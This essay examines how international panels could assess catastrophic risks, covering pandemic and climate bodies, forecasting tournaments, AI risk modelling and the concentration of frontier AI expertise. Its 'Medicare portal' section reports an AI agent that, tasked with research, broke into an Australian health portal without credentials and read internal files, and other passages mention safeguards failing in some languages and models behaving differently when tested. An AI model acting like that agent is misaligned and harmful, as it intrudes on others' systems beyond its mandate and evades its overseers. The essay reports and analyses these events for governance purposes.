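Detecting an outbreak is a different job from assessing pandemic risk. In *Pathways to an Intergovernmental Panel on Pandemics* (2025), Carlson, Trisos and colleagues examine proposals for a body like the IPCC that would take a long view of pandemics. Many existing advisory groups have only 10 to 30 members, whereas this panel would seek consensus among a large, globally representative group of scientists. If it followed the IPCC's procedures, its first report might not appear until the late 2030s. The panel would be far too slow to act on a warning from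 a local clinic, so Carlson and colleagues suggest that it also produce quick reviews and work with faster WHO groups.

Local knowledge would be more useful for the long-term questions Carlson and colleagues propose, such as which pathogens are most likely to cause a pandemic, how farming and the wildlife trade bring people into contact with animal diseases, which groups would suffer most, and which measures reduce transmission. They argue that health bodies tend to concentrate on whatever mattered in the last emergency. Covid-19 drew attention to contact with wildlife, but discrimination and sexual health matter for HIV and mpox, and livestock matter for influenza. A panel whose authors had dealt with different outbreaks would be less likely to treat Covid-19 as the model for the next pandemic.

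The response to a disease can also depend on local history. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) notes that during Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, manipulation of public opinion led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. Laboratory tests can measure how easily a virus spreads, but not whether people will let a vaccinator into their home.

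Bangladesh and a group of African countries proposed such a panel early in the negotiations on WHO's Pandemic Agreement. The idea disappeared from later drafts and is not in the agreement that countries adopted in May 2025, although governments could still set up a panel separately. Carlson and colleagues, several of whom have worked for the IPCC or its biodiversity counterpart, warn against copying those bodies' reliance on unpaid authors. They recommend grants towards salaries, paid travel and access to journals. Without this support, the panel might lack the scientists closest to new outbreaks.

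### AI harms in different places

People in many countries already use AI systems, so they can observe some of the harms. Segun and colleagues, researchers and practitioners from Africa, report that altered audio and automated accounts spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election, and that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. They rely largely on press and think-tank accounts, which do not establish how much AI added to propaganda that people would have spread anyway. But someone who follows politics in Amharic or Kiswahili is more likely to notice such material than a tester in San Francisco.

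In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI safety institute, government bodies from several countries, including Kenya, Japan and Britain, tested two models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about topics such as crime, privacy and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and had both people and another language model judge the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The automated judge's reliability also varied by language, so fluent speakers were needed to check the results as well as translate the prompts.

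These tests measured everyday misuse, not catastrophe, but a local weakness in a safeguard can have global consequences. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in Telugu, anyone with translation software can make the request in Telugu. Segun and colleagues want tests in at least 25 African languages, as part of an early warning system for harms. They also found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that no country on the continent had a dedicated AI safety institute.

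News reports offer another view of what people in different countries worry about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used the language model GPT-4o to summarise and classify the harms they described. Of 16,312 articles from 27 countries, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, while 7.24% mentioned existential risks. African outlets mentioned societal risks more often than those in any other region, in 55.6% of articles, and existential risks least often. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risks most often, but in only 9% of articles.

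The order of priorities was similar everywhere, which is some evidence against the idea that regions see very different harms. But the study covered only English-language outlets, none of them in Latin America, and these may copy one another's concerns. GPT-4o also put nearly 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. The researchers' own reading of that sample is more useful here, because they started with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies and had to add 16 categories, including over-reliance on AI and harm to mental health. Newspapers can therefore help an assessment decide which harms to consider, but the number of articles about a harm does not show how common it is.

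### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and the Australians didn't notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent turned to the portal after failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and it read parts of internal program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor".

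OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff read the message about a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

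Once they knew where to look, Australian staff confirmed the portal's vulnerability, decided how to respond, and searched their own logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI reported. They could not find out by themselves what the agent had been asked to do, or whether it had behaved similarly elsewhere, because OpenAI held those records. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

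The two kinds of evidence are useful together only if the developer discloses the incident. OpenAI has said that it now monitors models in real time during training and notifies those affected even before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. Kwon also said that the company would support mandatory reporting. An Australian author on an international panel could have explained the portal's weaknesses, but would not have known about the incident until OpenAI disclosed it.

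### Where local expertise adds nothing

Local expertise has least to offer on hazards, though how much it can offer depends on the risk. For extreme warming, regional authors can describe who is exposed and how they cope, but not how sensitive the climate is. For nuclear war, they can correct assumptions about crops, diets and food stores. They can't estimate the chance that a war will start, and they can do little to resolve modellers' dispute over how much soot it would produce. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia and colleagues' estimates with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect cities to produce less soot and the soot to spread less widely. Local surveys could show how much burnable material a city contains, but not how high the smoke would rise.

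Local experts can observe more of the hazard in natural pandemics than in engineered ones, because people and animals come into contact in particular places. If a pathogen is engineered, they might detect the first infections but would rarely know beforehand who was able to make it.

For AI, local experts can find weaknesses in particular languages, harms to users and poorly protected computer systems. They have no special insight into how likely an advanced system is to escape its developer's control. That depends on what the system can do, how it tends to behave and how well the developer contains it, and people can't learn these things by living in Nairobi or Canberra. Even the Medicare breach is little help in estimating the likelihood. To estimate how often agents exceed their limits, an assessor would need both the number of breaches and the number of runs in which one could have occurred.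 OpenAI holds the records for both. The organisations affected could at most help to count the breaches, and Services Australia did not detect its own.

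## Judging risks that have never happened

No AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, so even complete records of how often OpenAI's agents exceed their limits would not give the chance of one doing so. Estimating that chance requires imagining how a catastrophe might happen and judging how likely each step is. A risk is speculative to the extent that it has no past cases, experts dispute the models they use instead, and its probability therefore rests on judgement.

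Most catastrophic risks are speculative to some degree. There is no record of an engineered pandemic, though natural ones are well documented. Nuclear bombs have destroyed two cities, but no two countries have fired them at each other. Losing control of an advanced AI system has no close precedent, and researchers disagree even about which scenarios are plausible.

### What observations can settle

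Climate scientists can check some of their projections. The IPCC has revised its estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, both up and down as evidence came in. The fourth assessment gave a range of 2–4.5°C, and the fifth lowered the bottom to 1.5°C. V. Ramaswamy, who helped write the fifth assessment's summary, told Scientific American that new observations had cast doubt on earlier simulations. Scientists can also compare emissions scenarios with what has happened since. The IPCC said in a May 2026 statement that the scenarios in its sixth assessment start in 2015 and that the seventh will consider newer ones that reflect the decade since.

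But scientists can check climate projections only for years that have already passed, and in 2011–2020 the world was only about 1.1°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Projections of extreme warming are therefore still speculative in this respect, though the physics behind them is much better tested than any theory of how AI might escape control.

A long record can help people judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for the risk that natural hazards will wipe them out. The paper cites much higher estimates for all risks in the coming century, including those from new technology. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six, and the astronomer Martin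 Rees puts the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at one in two. These two figures cover different outcomes, so they are not strictly comparable, and neither comes from counting past cases.

Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, American researchers split a severe accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method suits AI less well because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose system that people use in countless settings.

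The modeller also has to know how the steps are related. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, each with an even chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If one underlying skill decides all five, they succeed or fail together, and the attack succeeds half the time. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence, although an AI system that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the relationships soon becomes unmanageable, because even ten parameters form 45 pairs.

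Insurers can correct mistakes like this in a flood model by checking it against past floods. Jackson and colleagues accept that AI modellers have no equivalent record. Without outcomes to compare it with, modellers cannot show that a model is accurate, and the purpose of the model is to prevent those outcomes.

### Cremer and Kemp's argument

When Cremer and Kemp circulated a first version of their critique in 2021, she worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field. They argue that where evidence is thin, researchers' moral and empirical assumptions shape the analysis, and that few people share the assumptions that dominate existential-risk research. They conclude that the field should bring in people who think differently and submit its recommendations to democratic scrutiny.

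If an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's future prospects, researchers have to decide which futures are worth having before they can recognise such a risk. In his later work, Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition would put a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

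Moral assumptions can also dominate an expected value calculation, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. In an example that Cremer and Kemp take from Bostrom, there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist. Reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point is then worth 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³² expected lives, which is far more than saving a billion people today. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed number of future people and the decision to count them equally with the living, and no observation could correct either.

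Cremer and Kemp's example of an empirical assumption is the belief that nobody can stop a powerful technology. In *The Precipice*, Ord considers AI the biggest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommends research into making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or halting it. Cremer and Kemp reply that countries have held back technology before, and that a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it.

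This premise is sound, but it applies to some questions more than others. Cremer and Kemp accept that most moral theories condemn extinction, and want researchers to study the risk of extinction or global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are desirable. An assessment that measured catastrophe by deaths, as definitions of global catastrophic risk do, would avoid much of the dispute over humanity's potential. It would still need assumptions about which technologies people can stop and which chains of events are plausible.

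Cremer and Kemp call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, which values moving beyond present human biology; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what people do now. As evidence that few people share this outlook, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp add that the field is concentrated in a few places and depends heavily on a few very wealthy donors.

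This is clearer evidence of the field's narrowness than of what everyone else believes. A survey of transhumanists shows who joins their association, but Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider population would answer. They also describe the techno-utopian approach as an ideal type, so an individual researcher may hold only part of it, and someone modelling harvests after a nuclear war needs none of it. They note that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Their evidence is a reason to check the field's assumptions but does not refute them.

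They offer three reasons for democratic scrutiny: the future of humanity is a shared concern, diverse groups reason better, and democratic control limits dangerous responses. The last is persuasive. Bostrom has argued that if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation, preventing this might require constant surveillance of everybody. The people who would have to live under that surveillance should decide whether the danger justifies it, and expertise in biology or computing does not settle the question.

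The evidence that diversity improves estimates is weaker. Cremer and Kemp rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in theory and in computer simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of individually stronger ones. But their model assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it, and a panel estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic has no such way to recognise a better estimate. Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. That evidence concerns how governments behave when voters can see the harm, so it is little help in judging how well a varied committee would estimate the probability of something nobody has seen.

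Their proposals also differ from the IPCC's inclusion mechanisms. They count nationality among the ways the field is too uniform, but they mainly want people with different values, beliefs and professional backgrounds, and they complain that moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. They also want ordinary citizens to deliberate on the recommendations. A rule on regional balance might do little to meet their criticism, because ten economists from ten countries could satisfy it even if they had all trained the same way.

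### Experts and skilled forecasters

Sceptics object that a more diverse panel may be no better calibrated than a narrow one. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Researchers can measure this for elections or oil prices by comparing many forecasts with the outcomes. They cannot do this for human extinction, so they have looked for indirect evidence.

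The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the main attempt to judge risks that have never happened, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in the relevant risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

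Superforecasters gave much lower estimates of catastrophic risk than specialists did, and the two groups did not converge even after months of debate in which they exchanged millions of words. The superforecasters' median forecast gave a 1.8% chance that a biological event would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The largest long-term disagreement was over extinction caused by AI. The following year, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to explore why they disagreed.

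By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on them overall. This weakens the case for dismissing either group because of its forecasting record. It does not show which group is right about 2100, since a person can predict next year's AI benchmarks well and still misjudge what a much more capable system would do.

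Bayes' rule also explains why short-term results help so little. After an observation, the odds that one view is right rather than another equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two views gave to that observation. If the worried and the sceptical both gave a milestone a 60% chance, the ratio is one, and reaching the milestone favours neither view. Something close to this happened in the tournament, where the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 short-term indicators. To learn more from the next few years, organisers would need questions on which the two sides expect different answers.

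Newer work has not closed this gap. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues (2026) noted that well-calibrated generalists could rival specialists on some estimates. But they left open whether these generalists could judge something as technical as how much an AI model would help an attacker with one particular step of a cyberattack.

The objection about calibration therefore stands, because no study shows that a varied panel would give more accurate probabilities of catastrophe. The tournament compared kinds of expertise, so it cannot show what participants from more countries would add, but it does show that a panel's membership can change its answer considerably. A panel of only specialists, or only superforecasters, would have reported a fairly narrow range, and readers would not have known that equally accurate forecasters disagreed with it. For speculative risks,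 including both groups helps readers see how uncertain the estimate is, which helps with error-checking even if nobody can say which error has occurred.

### Whether consensus hides the worst cases

An inclusive panel might also agree on an answer that is too mild. Members who disagree about extremes can usually accept a statement about the middle of the range, and governments may prefer it. The IPCC is a useful test case, since it has sought consensus for decades on a risk with a severe worst case.

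Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, counted mentions of each level of warming in the IPCC's fifth assessment and its special reports up to 2020, and compared the counts with a published estimate of how likely each level was. If carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, as it does by 2100 in many scenarios with little climate policy, warming of 3°C or more would have an estimated probability of about two-thirds, but it received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more would have a 10% probability and received less than 1% of the mentions. Over half of all mentions concerned 1.5°C, partly because governments had asked for a special report on that level.

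A later study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), covers the assessments from the first onward. The first four gave roughly equal attention to warming above and below 2°C. The fifth focused much more on 2°C, and in the sixth only 14% of mentions were above it. The special report does not explain this shift, because removing it lowers the share of mentions for 1.5°C in the sixth assessment only from 49% to 45%.

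Critics replied that the count misses much of the research on high warming. Most studies of climate impacts use RCP8.5, a very high-emissions scenario that implies about 4.3°C of warming, and some critics think this makes the literature too pessimistic. The lead author, Florian Jehn, answered that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, while the shift in which temperatures were mentioned was much stronger. Critics attributed that shift to the Paris Agreement, since authors naturally mention its targets often. In a discussion of *Betting on the best case*, Jehn and his co-authors also conceded that newer estimates of climate sensitivity have a narrower range than the one they used, but argued that the average had hardly changed.

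Counting temperature mentions is a crude measure, because a passing reference to the 1.5°C target counts the same as a detailed discussion of crop failure at 4°C. But most of the mentions above 4°C referred to something else, such as local temperatures, so the reports discussed extreme global warming even less than the totals suggest. There is good evidence that the IPCC focuses less on high warming than it once did, but weaker evidence that researchers neglect it.

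Jehn and colleagues suggest several causes, including policymakers' demands, the IPCC's consensus procedure and climate scientists' habit of avoiding drama. The timing suggests that policymakers' demands were the main cause. Governments adopted the 2°C goal in 2010 and added 1.5°C in 2015, and the reports' focus shifted in the fifth and sixth assessments. The IPCC had worked by consensus from the start, and its share of authors from the Global South had been growing since 1990, but neither had produced such a shift in the first four reports. The Synthesis Reports, which governments examine more closely than the chapters of other reports, also had the most balanced coverage. Consensus may still have affected particular sentences, but the IPCC's record suggests that an assessment neglects extreme outcomes mainly when governments are asking about something else.

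### Publishing the disagreement

*The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) proposes a body under the United Nations that would study only risks that could cause human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilisation. A single body would cover all of these risks, so that governments could compare nuclear war with AI or pandemics and see how the risks might interact.

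The panel would report where experts agree, where they disagree and how uncertain they are, without having to reach consensus. It would also include possibilities that most experts consider improbable but worth attention. For the forecasting tournament, this would mean publishing both groups' estimates with their reasons instead of negotiating a figure between them. Bressler and Alstott also propose some inclusion mechanisms similar to the IPCC's. Each report would have one leader from a developing economy and one from a developed economy, and each working group's five-member board would include at least two members from each kind of economy.

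Their endorsement rules could undo much of this. Each line of the summary would need 90% support from national delegates. If the IPCC's 195 members all joined and voted, 20 of them could remove a sentence reporting a disagreement they disliked. New topics would also need 90% support, so the same 20 could block a report on nuclear weapons before anyone wrote it. This is still better than the IPCC's procedure, which lets a single determined government keep a line out. Bressler has accepted that the need for endorsement might make the panel's findings more cautious than a single country's.

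The authors would also have to decide which disagreements deserve space. The IPCC asks whether a rival view has significant scientific support, a test that works in a large literature. In a field as concentrated as this one, it would favour views that a few institutes already publish. Critics have accused the UN AI Panel of smoothing over disagreement, but a panel that had recruited only one side could also hide disagreement while reporting its members' views faithfully.

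### Comparing independent models

Jackson and colleagues approach the problem through models. They held a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and combined the discussion with their own later analysis. Participants were close to agreeing that the field should maintain several models instead of looking for a single best one.

The paper compares two approaches. In the scenario-based approach, modellers choose particular chains of events, such as one type of attacker using AI against one type of target. The expected damage in a year is then roughly

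*number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.*

One approach is to estimate each quantity from historical data for a world without AI, then ask experts how much a system with given test results would change it. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. The network can include defences as well as attackers, and it gives the probability that harm will exceed a threshold that matters to regulators. But a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics in response to better defences.

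If models with different assumptions give similar answers, users can have more confidence in those answers. If the answers differ, modellers can trace the difference to the assumption responsible. In the dispute over nuclear winter, for example, researchers can see from the disagreement about soot what to study next. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different estimates of the expected damage but still rank the same safeguard first, and a government may need only the ranking.

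They also point to weather forecasting, where researchers combine models by Bayesian model averaging. This method weights each model's probability for an event by how well the model predicted past weather, then adds the weighted probabilities. Models of AI catastrophe can't be weighted this way because no such catastrophe has happened. Modellers can test parts of them, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps volunteers with one task, but they would still have to weight whole models by judgement. Averaging would then produce a single figure and hide the disagreement between models that made comparing them useful.

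Agreement between the models is also less reassuring if they share sources. Most of the paper's authors work at American and European organisations, and they include people who developed each of the two approaches. Some modellers have begun to replace scarce human experts with language models prompted to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the systems supplying the estimates resemble the ones being assessed. They also cite research showing that these estimates favour situations common in the training data. Agreement would mean more if the teams had different data, training and employers. That is a reason to include modellers from more countries, provided they build their own models instead of reviewing someone else's.

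Even independent teams may all leave out the same thing. Workshop participants thought that many current models, which cover only a small selection of scenarios, in effect give a minimum estimate of the risk. The problem is worst for loss of control over AI, because modellers have no past cases that could show what they have missed.

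## Frontier AI expertise held by a few firms and countries

Comparing independent models from more countries would work only if those countries had people who could build them. Whether they do is uncertain for frontier AI, because a few companies in two countries train most of the leading systems. Some researchers warn that a regionally balanced panel may therefore handle the science less well than one chosen purely for expertise. Whether they are right depends on what kind of expertise the panel needs.

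### How concentrated frontier AI is

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the most recent figures. It is the first report of the UN AI Panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, which are groups of linked chips used to train and run models, and China had 15%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

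The ranking is different for patents. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites data that put China far ahead of the United States.

| Measure | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| AI patents, 2023 data | 14.2% | 69.7% | 16.1% |

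The rest of the world has a small share on all three measures. Patents cover every kind of AI, so they are a poor guide to who leads at the frontier. Computing power is a better guide, although the list omits clusters that their owners keep secret. The figures show where people can practise training a frontier model, not how many experts each place has. People elsewhere may still understand these models well.

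Companies produced 91% of the notable models in 2025, so private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Even fewer firms supply the advanced chips these companies use. ASML in Europe, TSMC in East Asia and Nvidia in the United States each have at least 80% of the world market for one step in designing or making advanced AI chips.

Most African governments have done little on AI safety. Segun and colleagues found that 26.8% were active, or 11 of the 41 countries in a 2024 index. Only Kenya had evidence of government policies, government action and work by other organisations, the three categories in the index. Kenya's technology envoy has also taken part in the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reports that only one African country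 belongs to the network.

Iluobe and Selvan also read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and rated how much attention each gave to safety. They rated six low and only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, high. Where the strategies discussed safety, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy and bias, and contained little about increasingly capable frontier systems or the concentration of power.

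These ratings are two readers' judgements of official documents, which often promise more than a government can deliver. The index counts only the activity its researchers could find. Both measure official attention to AI safety, so a country with a weak strategy may still have excellent computer scientists. The bigger problem may be that its government doesn't know whom to nominate, or nominates no one, as happened with many developing countries in the IPCC's fourth assessment.

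### The trade-off between representation and competence

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered what an international commission on frontier AI would need. They thought the risks would be hard to understand because the technology changes quickly and there was little existing research. By comparison, a recent IPCC report had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. They therefore wanted the commission to choose highly competent experts working at the cutting edge. They warned that, because the subject is so uncertain and controversial, representation "may trade off against" the commission's ability to solve scientific problems and reach a meaningful consensus.

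One concern is that if governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the commission would have no established discipline like climate science to protect it from those governments' interests. The other is that if few people work at the cutting edge and most of them are in two countries, reserving seats for other regions could mean choosing weaker candidates.

Ho and colleagues still wanted broad geographic representation in the commission's main decision-making bodies and mostly scientists in its working groups. But they doubted that a commission that aimed for broad political representation could build a scientific consensus, and suggested that less formal panels might keep up better. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose products the commission would assess. Another, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN AI Panel.

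How much competence a panel loses under a regional rule depends on how many qualified people there are for the seats. Suppose 2,000 people in the world can do a certain job well, and 90% of them work in the United States or China. A panel that reserves 20 seats for other countries can still choose from 200 qualified people. The 20 it picks may be slightly weaker on average than the best 20 in the world, but the loss would probably be small. If only 100 people can do the job, just ten of them work elsewhere, and the panel cannot fill its 20 seats with qualified people. The share in the United States and China is 90% in both cases, so percentages such as 75% and 15% aren't enough to determine how much competence a panel would lose.

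### Four kinds of skill

An assessment of AI could draw on four skills: building a frontier system, evaluating one, judging published evidence, and judging how AI affects a society. These skills differ greatly in how many people have them and how quickly others could learn them. Little direct evidence exists on how long they take to learn, so the estimates here are rough.

Expertise in building frontier models is the most concentrated kind. Universities can teach the mathematics and programming, but people learn to train a frontier model mainly by working on one. Few projects are large enough to provide that experience, and Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training costs will reach $1 billion by 2027. A student starting now would need several years of study and then a job at one of a few firms. Countries that train model builders may also lose them, since an estimated 42% of top-tier AI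 researchers move abroad. Even a generous training programme would not give most regions experienced builders in time for a panel's next few reports.

Evaluators design tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, run them and interpret the results. They need access to the model but don't need to have trained it. Demanding tests also take a lot of computing power, and Segun and colleagues say the shortage of it makes complex automated evaluations difficult for African groups.

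Evaluators must also know how a result can mislead them. According to the United Nations report, a model may have memorised the answers during training, or it may recognise a test and behave differently from usual. The report also says that some tests have become too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one.

A good programmer or experimental scientist who joined an experienced team could probably learn to run such tests within months and to design good ones within a year or two. The UN AI Panel suggests regional safety institutes and technical secondments for regulators. Developers can also help by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that outsiders can practise on the model and examine its inner workings.

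The safety institutes offer some evidence of how quickly governments can build this expertise. Segun and colleagues list seven that followed the first AI safety summit in 2023, in the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada. Governments with money can therefore set up an evaluation body within about two years. But these governments could recruit people who already had the skills, so their experience does not show how long a country without such people would need.

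Experts outside the leading countries already have some of the knowledge that good evaluation requires. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't work reliably in African settings. The UN AI Panel notes, for example, that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages. A tester who had never used mobile money might not think to check for that kind of scam.

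Much of an assessor's work, however, is judging whether published studies used suitable data, made fair comparisons and support their conclusions. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists in many countries do similar work. They would need to learn how AI tests can mislead, but an experienced researcher could probably do that in a few months, partly because the literature is small.

Outsiders would miss some things that developers know. Much of the evidence on frontier models comes from the developers, and an outsider may not realise which tests a company would normally have run but did not report. Answering some questions, such as how a training method produces deceptive behaviour or what the next generation of models will do, depends heavily on experience inside a developer. A panel needs a few people with that experience, but they should not dominate the chapters that judge their own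 methods, the way authors from the scenario modellers' consortium did in the IPCC's sixth assessment.

Knowledge of how AI affects a society is the most widespread of the four skills, and the hardest for an outsider to learn quickly. The UN AI Panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers only young workers in certain jobs, but someone who knows the Danish labour market is well placed to judge whether its institutions explain the gap.

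Health care is similar. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat those at risk. Local doctors would need to learn only a little about AI to judge whether the software would work in a district without such clinics, but an engineer who knew only how accurately it read the images could not judge this. Published studies can't replace the doctors' knowledge because, according to the UN AI Panel, most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-language settings.

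The warning by Ho and colleagues is therefore strongest for expertise in building frontier AI, which an assessment needs least. Training and access could reduce the trade-off between inclusion and competence in evaluation within a few years. For the remaining work, a panel drawn only from the leading AI countries would probably be less competent than one drawn from more countries, particularly on social effects.

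### Experts outside the firms

Balancing nationalities on a panel cannot solve a shortage of access to frontier AI that also affects rich countries. A professor in Boston may have more computing power and better-funded colleagues than one in Nairobi, but neither can normally see how a company trained its latest model. The UN AI Panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Adding more Germans or Canadians to a panel would make it more international without necessarily adding anyone with inside knowledge of these systems.

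A panel could have members of many nationalities who work for only a few employers. Because so many leading researchers move abroad, its Indian, Iranian and Nigerian members could all work for companies in California. They might bring scarce technical skill and ties to their home countries. But they would share their employers' assumptions and interests, and their knowledge of conditions at home might be out of date.

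Organisers of a frontier AI panel therefore need to consider members' employers and funders as well as their countries. They could cap the number of members with ties to any one developer, or reserve a minimum number of seats for academics and civil society researchers. Too strict a cap would exclude almost everyone who has trained a frontier model, since most of them work for developers. A panel could instead question current employees without making them members, or appoint people who have recently left a developer. Former employees may still hold shares in the company or have confidentiality obligations to it.

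### Whether to include the Global South from the start

Shortly before the first AI safety summit in 2023, Sumaya Nur Adan published *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which notes that posts represent their authors' views. The article sets out the arguments on both sides. Adan later helped to write the African safety agenda with Segun and colleagues.

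Adan gives three reasons why policymakers in rich countries may prefer small forums. Smaller groups of more similar countries agree more easily. The countries that host the leading developers may be able to prevent most of the risk alone. And rules agreed by a few countries can spread later. The European Union's data protection law influenced other countries, and a plan for a global minimum tax grew from discussions in the OECD and G20 to include more than 130 countries.

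Her main reply is that AI capabilities spread as development becomes cheaper, so rules that cover only today's leaders will probably fail eventually. For some risks, even one missing country matters. Tools for designing biological molecules need relatively little computing power, and if a single country let someone publish a dangerous one, people everywhere could use it.

She also thinks that countries included early are more likely to stay committed and can object before the first agreements set the terms of debate. She blames exclusion for the failure of two agreements led by large economies, one on investment and one on counterfeiting. Countries left out of Western discussions might join a rival coalition, perhaps led by China.

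Adan adds that the Global South has expertise to offer, some of it gained by labelling the data developers use and by dealing with AI problems that rich countries seldom see. She also argues that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it.

She is discussing negotiations over rules, however, and some of these arguments apply differently to a scientific assessment. The claim that a few countries can prevent most of the risk supports letting them reach an agreement first, but not letting their scientists alone judge the evidence, because an assessment does not need to control anyone's behaviour. Speed matters for both, but an assessment panel can save time by publishing its disagreements instead of resolving them, while negotiators have to agree on a joint rule.

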